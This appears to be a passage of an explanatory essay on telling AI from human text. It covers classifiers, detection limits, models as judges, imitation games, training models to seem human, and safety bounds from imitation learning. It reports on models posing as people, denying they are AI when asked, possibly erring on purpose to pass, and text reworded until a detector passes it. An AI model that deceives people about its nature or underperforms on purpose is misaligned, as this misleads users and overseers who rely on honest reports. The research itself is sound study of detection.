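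Practice with feedback raised judges' scores only slightly, and not significantly in any task. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues told judges after each practice trial whether they were right, then tested them without feedback. The largest gain they describe was for eye movements, from 57.5 to 62 percent. In their discussion, they say that feedback improved people's recognition of human answers, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

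The practice was also very short, with 40 trials for captions and word associations and 16 for conversations. If the practice trials had the usual mix, a judge saw only about four captions from each of the five programs. The intelligence analysts who took a course on AI-generated pictures did improve, so people may be able to learn to tell AI from humans in these tasks too.

### A simple program as judge

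Zhang and colleagues also trained programs as judges, using a standard method called a support vector machine. For captions, it works like this:

1. The 4,096 numbers in each caption's embedding place the caption as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.
2. The program looks for a flat boundary with human captions on one side and machine captions on the other. In two dimensions, the boundary would be a straight line.
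3. If several boundaries would work, it chooses the one with the widest empty strip on either side, so that a new caption close to an old one will probably land on the correct side. The points at the edge of the strip are the support vectors.
4. Human and machine captions overlap in practice, so the program allows some points on the wrong side but tries to keep them few and close to the boundary.

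The finished judge is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{4096}x_{4096} + b$$

Here the *x*'s are the caption's numbers, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. A score above zero means "machine". The researchers trained on nine tenths of the captions, tested on the rest and repeated this until they had tested every caption.

| Task | Humans and machines recognised by people | Humans and machines recognised by the classifier | Detectability, people | Detectability, classifier |
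|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67%, 46% | 72%, 83% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Conversation | 66%, 47% | 65%, 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Naming objects | 53%, 63% | 90%, 72% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 63%, 50% | 79%, 80% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The classifier had less information than people did in all four of these tasks. It never saw the pictures, and in the conversation task it read one sentence at a time, while people read whole chats. The programs that were hard to recognise also differed between people and the classifier. BlenderBot was the hardest for people and the easiest for the classifier, perhaps because its chats made sense as conversations but its sentences had a recognisable style.

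For word association, Zhang and colleagues report that the classifier "vastly outperformed" people, even though the judges could draw on all their knowledge of English. The classifier was a support vector machine that used only the distance between cue and reply, which amounts to applying a single cut-off to that distance.

But that comparison is partly unfair. The researchers trained three classifiers, which measured distance with embeddings from Word2Vec, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Three of the five programs had chosen their replies by finding the closest words in those same embeddings, so each classifier was almost perfect at recognising the program that shared its embeddings. The researchers pooled the three classifiers' verdicts to reduce this problem, but if each program produced an equal share of the machine replies, one in five verdicts on those replies still came from a classifier that shared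 the program's embeddings. If those verdicts were all correct and the others were right 60 percent of the time, the pooled figure would be 68 percent.

The caption result may also be somewhat too high. The 229 workers wrote ten captions each on average, and the researchers don't mention keeping each worker's captions together when they divided the data for training and testing. The classifier may therefore have learned some workers' habits in training and recognised them in the test captions. For word association, the researchers took a similar precaution by never using the same cue for both training and testing.

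### Fewer examples and unfamiliar programs

The caption classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, while people had none. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it on 40 captions, the number people had seen in practice, it did worse than people. On conversations, with 16 examples, the two were about equal. Among the language tasks, the classifier stayed ahead only on word association, probably because it had just one cut-off to place there, and 40 examples are plenty for that but very few for setting 4,096 weights. It also stayed ahead on naming objects and on eye movements.

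A judge may also face a program that was not in the training data. The researchers tested this by training classifiers on all but one of the programs and testing them on the one left out. Accuracy fell, but the classifiers still beat people on captions and word association. On conversation, they did slightly worse than people. Training on a single program and testing on the others lowered accuracy further. A detector therefore needs examples from many programs, including new programs as they come out.

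ChatGPT, which had no special training for the task, had mixed results as a judge. It did worse than people on captions, by nearly ten points. It did slightly better than people on word association and better on all three vision tasks, by up to eight points for eye movements.

The AI judge did poorly on conversations until the researchers put one labelled chat in the prompt. It then recognised 59 percent of people and 56 percent of machines, about as well as human judges overall. It was very good at judging chats between a person and a machine, but close to chance when both speakers were people or both were machines.

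The example may explain this pattern, because it showed one human and one AI. If it led ChatGPT to label one speaker human and the other AI in every chat, ChatGPT would get exactly one speaker right in a chat between two people or two machines, for an accuracy of 50 percent. Mixed chats do have one of each, so ChatGPT would only have to identify which was which. Giving it one example of each kind of chat would test this explanation.

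### How far apart human and machine answers are

A good classifier also shows how large the total variation distance between human and machine answers must be. If *H* and *M* are the probabilities for people and machines, the distance is

$$D = \max_A \big|M(A) - H(A)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|M(x) - H(x)\big|$$

where *A* is any set of answers and *x* is a single answer. A judge who only sees the answer has to choose a set *A* to call "machine" and call everything else "human". If half the answers come from machines, the judge's accuracy is

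$$\tfrac{1}{2}M(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - H(A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M(A) - H(A)\big) \le \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

No judge's accuracy can exceed (1 + *D*)/2, so any judge's accuracy sets a minimum for *D*. The caption classifier's average accuracy of 0.775 means that human and machine captions are at least 2 × 0.775 − 1 = 0.55 apart, ignoring sampling error and any help the classifier may have had from familiar workers. Single sentences of conversation are at least 0.32 apart.

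People's detectability of 0.57 for captions shows only that the distance between human and AI captions is at least 0.13. Someone with only the human verdicts might have thought the captions were nearly the same. People's failure therefore reflects their limits as judges more than the similarity of the captions. Segersven and Henttonen make a similar point about their Finnish test, where low accuracy could mean that the model imitated people skilfully or that the judges weren't very good.

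The figure of 0.55 describes all the programs in the classifier's data together. The programs' average distance from people is at least as large as the distance from people to the mixture of programs, so it is also at least 0.55, but the best imitator could be much closer to people.

A classifier, like a person, may fail to tell AI answers from human ones even when they differ. When the task was to name the main colour of a picture, people told them apart better than the support vector machine did. The machine's description of the picture came from the last layer of an image-recognition network, and late layers tend to discard colour. When the researchers used an early layer instead, the machine's accuracy rose significantly, although the answers were the same.

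### Whether detection has a limit

In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues used total variation distance to argue that reliable detection could become impossible. They score a detector by how often it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, and prove that this share can't exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + D - \tfrac{D^2}{2}$$

If *D* is 0.1, even a perfect detector ranks only about 60 percent of such pairs correctly. As language models get better at imitating human writing, *D* should shrink, bringing every detector closer to chance. The researchers also showed that running a machine's text through a paraphrasing program could defeat several detectors.

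The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how small *D* is. *D* was still large with GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple model on 12 features of the short-story answers, such as length, typos and punctuation. It correctly sorted 92.5 percent of pairs into human and AI, down from 98.3 percent with GPT-4. Sadasivan's formula gives a *D* of at least 0.61 for that result, and at least 0.5 for 87.5 percent, the bottom of the 95 percent interval.

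GPT-5 was writing in its normal style, so this doesn't measure how well it can imitate people when told to. It does show that a better model doesn't automatically come close to human writing. Companies mostly train models to be helpful, and a helpful answer can be tidier than what a person would type.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan that a detector can make up for a small distance between human and machine writing by using more text. Unless the two are exactly the same, a detector with enough independent samples from one source can tell whether that source is human or machine. The amount needed grows roughly as 1/*D*², where *D* is the distance, so halving the distance requires about four times as much text.

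The conversation classifier illustrates this. It is right about 66 percent of the time on one sentence. With 11 independent sentences from the same speaker, it could take a majority vote, and it would be right if at least 6 of the 11 verdicts were:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.66^k\,0.34^{11-k} \approx 0.87$$

A classifier that was right only 55 percent of the time would need about 125 sentences to do as well.

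Sentences from one speaker are not independent, though, because some programs are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the classifier recognises 80 percent of one program's sentences and 54 percent of another's, for an average of 67 percent. With a majority verdict over 11 sentences, it would catch the first program 99 percent of the time and the second only 61 percent, for an average of 80 percent. That average would be 88 percent if it recognised 67 percent of each program's sentences. If it recognises less than half of a program's sentences, more text makes the majority verdict worse.

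Longer texts also help only judges who can use the extra material. Hager and colleagues found that people, language models and a commercial detector did not become steadily more accurate with longer conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. A long conversation gives a model more chances both to make a mistake and to support its invented character.

### Why most of the flagged captions could be human

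In these experiments, half the answers came from machines. Suppose that only 10 percent of the captions on a website did, and that its owners ran the caption classifier on 1,000 of them. It would flag 83 of the 100 machine captions. It would also flag 28 percent of the 900 human captions, which is 252. The chance that a flagged caption came from a machine would be

$$\frac{83}{83 + 252} \approx 25\%$$

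Three of every four accusations would be false. The same calculation for other shares, and for an average human judge, gives:

| Share of captions from machines | Flagged by the classifier and really from a machine | Flagged by a person and really from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% |
| 1% | 3% | 1% |

If machines wrote 10 percent of the captions, the classifier would label about 73 percent of all captions correctly, while someone who called every caption human would be correct about 90 percent of the time. The classifier would still be useful for choosing which captions to examine more closely, since flagged captions would be two and a half times as likely as the average caption to come from a machine.

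One remedy is to raise the detector's cut-off. Among 100 machine captions and 900 human ones, a detector that caught only half of the machine captions but wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the human ones would flag 50 and 9, so about 85 percent of its flags would be correct. Another remedy is to judge accounts instead of single captions. If the classifier flagged all five captions from an account, the odds that the account is a machine would rise by a factor of (0.83/0.28)⁵, or about 230. Starting from a 10 percent chance, that gives 96 percent if the five results are independent. The real figure would be lower, because a person with an unusually tidy style could have all five captions flagged for the same reason.

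### Language models as judges

Inverse Turing Bench tests judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party games. Each pair has one conversation with a human witness and one with a machine, and the judge must say which is which. The human score is how often the original questioners were right.

| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% |
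| GPT-5.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60% |
| The human questioners | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% |

(Where a model ran with several settings, the table gives its best score.)

Newer and larger models were usually better judges. GPT-4 did badly in 2024, when Rathi and colleagues had it read older transcripts. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to Opus 4.6, which scored 77.6 percent without it and 77.9 percent with the maximum.

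GPTZero relies mainly on how predictable the wording is. When it labeled each witness separately instead of comparing two, it was right 77 percent of the time. By the formula above, the witnesses' messages must be at least about 0.55 apart, roughly the same minimum as for captions. The people in these games missed most of that difference, even though they could ask anything they liked.

The results look very different when the machine had a persona:

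| Judge | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| The human questioners | 69% | 40% |

About half of the pairs included a persona. Personas lowered the two language models' accuracy to near chance and people's accuracy to well below it, so they also fooled the better judges much of the time. Still, Opus 4.6 was right 19 percentage points more often than the people who had talked to these witnesses.

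GPTZero did about as well with personas as without. It had trouble with ELIZA, which it identified only 59 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA's rule-based replies don't have the statistical patterns of language model text, but anyone who follows the conversation can see they make little sense. A judge that checked both the statistical patterns and whether the replies made sense might catch nearly everything in this set.

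That would probably not last. Jones and Bergen revised their persona prompts to fool people, not GPTZero. Someone could test each message on the detector and reword it until it passed. As Hager and colleagues point out, the best judges also had the advantage of coming out after the models they were judging, so they may have been trained on text from those models.

GPT-5 was an even better judge in the short-story test. Its d′ was 2.09 when looking for the AI's answer and 2.01 when looking for the human's, far above people's scores. The highest possible value was about 2.56, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only four verdicts in each order. But GPT-5 was judging its own answers, which may be easier for it to recognise than another model's.

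GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It often cited an analytical tone, easy reading and plenty of detail as signs of AI, but it was more likely to label text with those features human. A teacher who used such a model to check essays could get a correct verdict with a false reason, and a student who responded to that reason would not be addressing what led to the verdict.

### Models that call nearly everyone human

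Other studies from 2026 found that language models were worse judges than people. In the Turing Hotel, the group chats run by Di Maio and colleagues, 17 people and 19 AI participants tried to identify the humans in their rooms. The people were 72 percent accurate and the AI participants were 47 percent accurate.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only half of the participants that people labelled human were human, so people mislabelled one machine for every human they identified. Their total errors (missed humans plus machines labelled human) therefore equalled the number of humans. If the published figures pool all the individual labels, 28 percent of the participants being judged were human, and someone who labelled every participant a machine would also have been 72 percent accurate.

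People did have some ability to tell the difference. They found 66 percent of the humans and, by the same arithmetic, correctly left out about 75 percent of the machines, for a detectability of about 0.70. (Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted only if it named all the humans and nobody else, which is hard to reconcile with so many wrong names.)

The machines were fairly easy to spot. People wrote about five words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many and made half as many spelling mistakes. The AI judges had the same evidence but called too many participants human. They were small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and small models also did badly on Inverse Turing Bench.

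Speech gives similar results. *A Preliminary Turing Test for Speech-to-Speech Interaction* (2026) tested nine models as judges of recorded dialogues. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for people, and several labelled most dialogues as two humans talking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63 percent of the time.

### Seven chatbots that caught three machines

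Researchers at Paris Cité University published the most extreme result in October 2026. Seven chatbots acted as judges and could ask a witness up to ten questions before deciding whether it was human. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, reports that they caught an AI in 3 of 238 tests, but Agarwal gives the figure as 3 of 98.

The two figures probably describe the same result. Twenty people took part as witnesses, so if each of the seven chatbots questioned all of them, 140 tests had human witnesses and the other 98 had AI witnesses. According to Müller, the judges caught 6.1 percent of AI witnesses with short instructions and none with detailed ones. That would fit two sets of 49 tests, with three AI witnesses caught in the first set and none in the second. The fair figure is therefore 3 in 98, because the tests with human witnesses had no machine to catch.

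The chatbots leaned heavily towards "human" for all witnesses, and more so for AI witnesses than for people. On average, they put the chance that a witness was human at 88 percent for AI witnesses and 78 percent for people. They caught only 3 percent of the AI witnesses, so detectability could not have been above about 0.52 even if they had recognised every person.

This seems to contradict the 78 percent for Opus 4.6, but the tests differed in several ways:

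| Test | What the judge saw | How the machine behaved | Result for AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Two answers side by side | Wrote in its usual style | GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 |
| Inverse Turing Bench, no persona | Two finished conversations | Tried to seem human | Opus 4.6 right in 96% |
| Inverse Turing Bench, persona | Two finished conversations | Played a character | Opus 4.6 right in 59% |
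| Paris study | One witness, questioned live | Tried to seem human, half with detailed rules | 3 of 98 machines caught |

The side-by-side format helps a judge who leans towards "human", because one of the two has to be the machine. But the format can't be the whole explanation. The Paris chatbots rated machines as more human than people, so they would presumably have picked the wrong one in many pairs too.

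The machines' instructions matter more. The detailed version in Paris told the models to keep a consistent personality, give short and varied answers, and make occasional small mistakes, much like the personas that cut Opus 4.6 from 96 to 59 percent. The short version only told them to hide that they were AI and to write like a person, yet judges caught just 3 of 49 machines. They caught none with the detailed version, but that difference is too small to show that the detailed rules helped.

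The judges were also older models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, which came out later that year, scored only 60 percent on Inverse Turing Bench.

Finally, the chatbots in Paris had to think of their own questions, and they may have chosen badly. They asked most often about feelings, memories and behaviour, which made up 38 percent of their questions. They most often justified their verdicts by whether the witness's personality and emotions seemed genuine. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. In the few cases where a chatbot caught a machine, the main clue was that the machine's answers were too structured and uniform.

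The human witnesses may also have made the test harder, because all 20 belonged to the research group. People who study AI may write more carefully than the average person online, and a judge that expects humans to be casual could mistake them for machines.

The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to show Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the Paris transcripts, first one at a time and then in pairs, and afterwards let them question the same witnesses. If they judged the transcripts well but did poorly when they asked the questions, their questions would be the problem. If they still called nearly everyone human when reading one transcript at a time but did well with pairs, a stricter cut-off for calling a witness human might be enough to correct the error.

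## What passing or failing shows about a model's capabilities

Even a judge who always identified the machine correctly would not show whether it could do anything difficult. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can caption photographs about as well as people do. Ranking programs by win rate would therefore place these two about level, despite their difference in ability.

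### What a model has to do to pass

To pass a short live test, a model has to control its style, invent a plausible life story, keep it consistent for a few minutes and leave most of its knowledge out of its replies. ELIZA can't do this. A model that passes can follow detailed instructions about how to write while replying to whatever a stranger types.

But the model doesn't have to work on anything for long. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters, and a witness typically sent about four messages in a five-minute conversation, for a total of at most 1,200 characters, or roughly 200 words. In the fifteen-minute games, the typical maximum was about 600 words. A model could manage that and still lose track of its work halfway through a day of programming.

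A model doesn't have to solve hard problems to pass, and solving them can count against it, since not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Suppose a model could prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Few judges would ask for a proof, it wouldn't fit into 300 characters, and producing one would immediately identify the witness as a model. Mathematicians, however, can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it.

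A model can also fail by being honest. In 19 percent of games, the judge asked outright whether a witness was human, and a model that answered truthfully would probably lose. The model also makes up a job and family, which the judge cannot check.

In UC San Diego's article, Bergen says the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. He adds that such traits "aren't the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thinks Turing was imagining.

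### Why a capable model can fail

ELIZA fails because no instructions could make it understand what people tell it. Language models often fail for other reasons, and researchers can check for each of them:

| Reason for failing | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | ELIZA | See whether it still fails with many different prompts |
| The prompt doesn't ask for imitation or explain how to do it | GPT-4.5 without a persona | Add a persona |
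| Training makes the model refuse or say that it is an AI | GPT-3.5 in the ten live games | Remove the safeguards and test the same model again |
| Its replies come too fast or are too long | GPT-3.5 in the same games | Match speed and length to the human witness |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's parameters. So even when it was failing, GPT-4.5 already had the abilities it needed to pass, except perhaps the ability to work out for itself what would seem human.

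Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA with the undergraduates or with the paid workers. With the two groups combined, its lead of about 12 points is probably real, but small given how much more capable it is than ELIZA.

A fair ranking would also require putting the same effort into writing prompts for every model. Before their main study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven models and chose the combinations that did best. That is a sensible way to find out whether any model can pass, but another model might have done better with a prompt written for it.

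A judge can also recognise a model from details unrelated to the quality of its answers. Zhao and colleagues took their short stories from a test of whether people understand deception, irony and persuasion. A judge who recognises GPT-5's answer by its dense punctuation has learned nothing about whether GPT-5 understood the story.

### Training a model to seem human

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained models to seem human, much as Jones and Bergen had suggested developers could, although these models still received a character to play. The researchers first used Jones and Bergen's transcripts to build a score for human-likeness:

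1. They started with 1,116 games and dropped those in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557.
2. GPT-5 read both conversations from each game, guessed which witness was human and listed three to five traits that had helped it decide. This produced 2,735 statements.
3. A program sorted similar statements into 53 groups, and a language model merged these into 32 traits.
4. GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait. A statistical model learned how much weight each rating should have, and the researchers kept the 16 traits with the largest weights.

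The score is a weighted sum of the ratings, *a*:

$$\text{score} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_{16}a_{16} + b$$

The higher the score, the more likely it is that the witness is human. These are some of the weights:

| Trait | Weight | One extra point multiplies the odds of a human by |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | +1.37 | 3.9 |
| Makes small typos and uses informal grammar | +0.71 | 2.0 |
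| Writes in lowercase | +0.47 | 1.6 |
| Uses slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| Uses casual, playful humour | −0.31 | 0.7 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 had listed all of these as signs of a human, but the last three count against the writer being human. This may be because many of the machines in these games were given personas that called for slang, so they used more of it than people did. The traits also overlap, since someone who writes in slang is usually brief too, and the score already includes credit for brevity.

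The score identified witnesses correctly 77 percent of the time, versus 65 percent when GPT-5 compared the two conversations and chose one. GPT-5's ratings therefore contained information that its choices did not reflect. The score also worked on doctor-patient conversations from a separate study, ranking a human patient above one played by GPT-3.5 about 91 percent of the time, though only 13 people had played the human patients.

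To train models on the score, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients and had several language models write seven conversations with a doctor for each one. They then picked out 7,175 pairs of conversations about the same patient with clearly different scores. The training method, direct preference optimization, uses such pairs to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_0(r)}\right]\right)$$

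Here *c* is the conversation with the higher score and *r* is the other one. π is the probability the model being trained gives a text, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The result gets smaller as *c* becomes more likely and *r* less likely than before training.

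The researchers trained seven models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found no clear link between a model's size and how much its score improved. They also asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two chatbot patients and say which seemed more human. In 326 comparisons, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 62 percent of the time, the original version 54 percent and GPT-4o-mini 34 percent. By the researchers' ratings, the trained version would beat the original in about 55 percent of direct comparisons, a modest improvement. No human patients took part, so we don't know whether the trained model could pass as one.

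GPT-4o-mini came last even though it scored highest of the three models on both tests of emotional intelligence. On EQ-Bench 3, it scored 61, compared with 55 for the original Qwen model and 52 for the trained one. Skill at handling emotions evidently didn't make up for sounding like a chatbot. Of the 55 participants who explained how they had decided, 22 mentioned brevity and 17 mentioned replies that were too polite or formal.

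Hasan and colleagues say that the training left the models' overall performance intact, but they tested only emotional intelligence, not maths, programming or factual knowledge. On EQ-Bench 3, a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 34 to 47 and one with 8 billion rose from 41 to 49, while most of the larger models barely changed. The paper gives two different results for one of the large models, one slightly above its original score and one slightly below. A model that has learned to be brief and not to explain too much might well give worse answers to questions that need an explanation.

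### Imitating one particular person

Sounding human is also different from sounding like a particular person. In the ranking test from *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), imitations of a volunteer did well with strangers but not with acquaintances. The researchers built the five imitations from the volunteer's old private messages, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model.

Five of the judges were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer, and they preferred one of the imitations to the real replies. The other seven had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. They ranked the real reply first most often and thought the strangers' favourite was among the least convincing imitations.

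This reversal is striking, but the strangers' rankings came from only five people. The published significance tests treat every ranking as independent, although each judge ranked replies to many questions. The study also had only one volunteer, so we can't tell whether other people would be as hard to imitate.

The imitations that did best with friends combined two methods. The researchers trained the model further on the volunteer's old messages, which helped it copy their style in everyday chat. They also used a program to look up relevant old messages and add them to the prompt, which helped more with questions about opinions. When asked about films, the model with only the extra training wrote that it liked mysteries and sci-fi and returned the question. The model with only the lookup named *The Lord of the Rings*, but its wording sounded less like the volunteer's.

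In their Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate a real person without extra training. They gave it his personality test results, his 2,400-word autobiography and relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages. In the rounds against this system, he was answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

The researchers also had ten groups of three friends play the game without a machine. Judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, so the friends imitated one another successfully 43 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the system. With so few rounds, either the friends or the system could be better at imitation.

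Nobody told the system's judges that an AI might be playing. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player could have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. The system may therefore have been better at passing as a person than as the specific person it was imitating.

The model often gave itself away by overdoing the style of the person it was imitating. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh" and wrote "let's gooooo" too early in a conversation. When a friend called it incompetent, it didn't argue back as the real person would have. This may have been partly because the prompt included an instruction to stay on topic.

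Copying how someone writes is also much easier than predicting what they will say or do. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies that gave models more than 500 of a person's survey answers. The models' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own.

### When models imitate one another

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, extend the test so that any program can try to pass as any other. Suppose Gemini is imitating Claude Opus. A copy of Opus acts as the judge, and half the time it is talking to Gemini and half the time to another copy of Opus. In general, *A* passes as *B* if

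$$P(B \text{ judges correctly}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is how far above chance the judge may be.

The researchers ran 2,160 games with nine models. Each model's score is the average of how often it fooled the others and how often it was right as a judge. The last column of the table gives each model's rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several ordinary benchmarks.

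| Model | Fooled the judge | Right as judge | Average | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 75% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% | 71% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% | 47% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% | 45% | 8 |
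| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% | 9 |

The average puts the models in nearly the same order as the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the average includes each model's skill as a judge, which an ordinary imitation test doesn't measure. On imitation alone, DeepSeek comes second, and the correlation with the benchmarks is 0.73. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

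GPT-5.4's lead as an imitator is partly due to how the games were scored. As a judge, it called almost everything an imitation, including 32 of 39 copies of itself. Games with this judge counted toward every other model's score, but not toward GPT-5.4's own. Gemini fooled GPT-5.4 in only 2 of 38 games, but fooled the other seven models in about 82 percent of games.

Success at imitation may track ability more closely here than in tests with human judges, because model judges ask harder questions. About 63 percent of the games with recognisable lines of questioning included maths, science, coding, factual or similar questions. But 89 percent included questions about style, identity or the model's usual behaviour, and these often mattered more. Opus caught Qwen3 in 24 of 25 games when it could ask anything, but in only 7 of 25 when the researchers told it to ignore style and identity and ask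 at least one question that tested ability. Qwen3 is a much weaker model, so Opus can't have been testing its abilities very well.

Passing isn't always transitive. If *A* passes as *B* and *B* passes as *C*, *A* may still fail to pass as *C*, because *C* is now the judge and may notice something that *B* missed. With ε set to zero, passing was transitive in just under 60 percent of cases.

A model can also fail because it lacks a single piece of information. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a program whose copies all know a secret password and ask for it. An imitator without the password fails every time, however capable it is, but it passes every time if it can ask a copy for the password beforehand. In practice, letting Gemini talk to a copy of Opus beforehand made its imitation almost impossible to detect. In some other pairs, this made the imitation worse because the imitator caricatured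 what it had seen, much as Wellyanto's system did with "Yo bruh".

Mitropolsky and colleagues conclude that their scores contain useful information about these nine models, but don't claim that they measure general intelligence.

### Would a longer test with expert judges measure ability?

The best reply to these objections is that they apply to short tests with ordinary judges, and that a weak model would not pass hours of expert questioning. Suppose a human expert solves 60 percent of a set of problems and a model solves 30 percent. The judge picks whoever solves more as the human and tosses a coin if they tie. With one problem, the judge picks the model about 35 percent of the time, but with twenty, only about 2 percent.

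Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, experts in AI or psychology as judges, rewards for correct verdicts and practice with feedback. These changes would probably make the machine easier to catch, but not necessarily by exposing limits in its abilities. For example, an AI expert might recognise a very capable model by its phrasing.

Extra questions help only some judges. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus caught it 40 percent of the time with one question and 90 percent with three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral, the weakest model, almost every time, however many questions Ministral could ask. Harder questions don't always help either. When the researchers also told judges to choose difficult questions, Opus caught Qwen3 in 15 of 25 games instead of 7, but Gemini's result fell from 22 to 15.

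To measure ability, a longer test would need:

- judges who know the subject well enough to check the answers, and who earn more for being right
- human witnesses who are experts too, with the same time and tools as the model
- tasks that take hours, such as writing a program and then changing it when the requirements change
- an editor or program that evens out the style and timing of the answers, so that judges have to rely on their content
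- models with no trained refusals, each tested with several prompts
- a moderately capable machine as well as a very weak one, to check that judges can detect smaller differences.

A pass would then be strong evidence that the model can do these tasks about as well as the experts it faced. A failure would still be ambiguous, because a judge might recognise the model for being too good. If the human expert solved 60 percent of the problems and the model solved 90 percent, the model might have to make mistakes on purpose to pass.

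Once judges check every answer, researchers can count the correct ones, and nobody needs to guess who is human. Questioning would still be useful, because a judge can follow up on a weak answer and ask things the model can't have memorised from a published benchmark. But the model doesn't have to pretend to be human for that. An examiner could question it about its work, as Turing's examiner questioned the machine about its sonnet.

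## What human-likeness shows about safety

Whether a model's answers sound human matters for judging what it might do, though not for measuring its ability. People know from long experience roughly how often a nurse harms a patient or a clerk steals from the till. If a model behaved almost exactly as a trustworthy person would, that experience would apply to the model too.

### What a close copy of a person would guarantee

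Total variation distance, the largest gap between two sources' probabilities for any set of outputs, makes this argument exact. Let *H* be the probabilities of one person's outputs, *M* the machine's and *d* the distance between them. Then for any set *B* of harmful outputs,

$$M(B) \le H(B) + d$$

This holds for every set of outputs at once, so nobody has to understand how the machine works or list the dangers in advance, whereas ordinary safety tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

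But *d* is added to the person's risk, so when that risk is tiny, even a small *d* can be far larger. Suppose the person would do something disastrous in one conversation in a million. If *d* is 0.01, the machine could do it in about one conversation in a hundred, or 10,000 times as often. At 1,000 conversations a day, that allows about ten disasters a day. The guarantee is useful only if *d* is about as small as the risk people are willing to take.

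Small differences between a copy and the person also add up. If the distance between their replies is at most 0.01 at each point in a conversation, the distance between whole conversations of 50 replies can reach 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. One odd reply can take a conversation somewhere the person would never have let it go, where examples of the person's behaviour are little help in predicting what the copy will do.

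### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a related guarantee that allows for such detours. Their program learns to act like a particular person while it is already at work:

1. It starts with a list of possible descriptions of how the person acts and gives each one a weight. Whenever the person acts, descriptions that predicted the action well gain weight.
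2. It keeps a shortlist of the descriptions with enough weight. A number α sets how much is enough.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any description on the shortlist gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

Suppose that under one description the person answers an email 70 percent of the time and waits 30 percent of the time, while under another the figures are 60 and 40. The program answers 60 percent of the time, waits 30 percent and asks 10 percent. If the person would never delete the company's files under at least one shortlisted description, the program never deletes them on its own. As long as the correct description is on the shortlist, the program can't choose any action on its own more often than the person would.

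Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million possible descriptions. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the program requested the agent's help about 487 times per run, for roughly 4 percent of recommendations, and no client quit.

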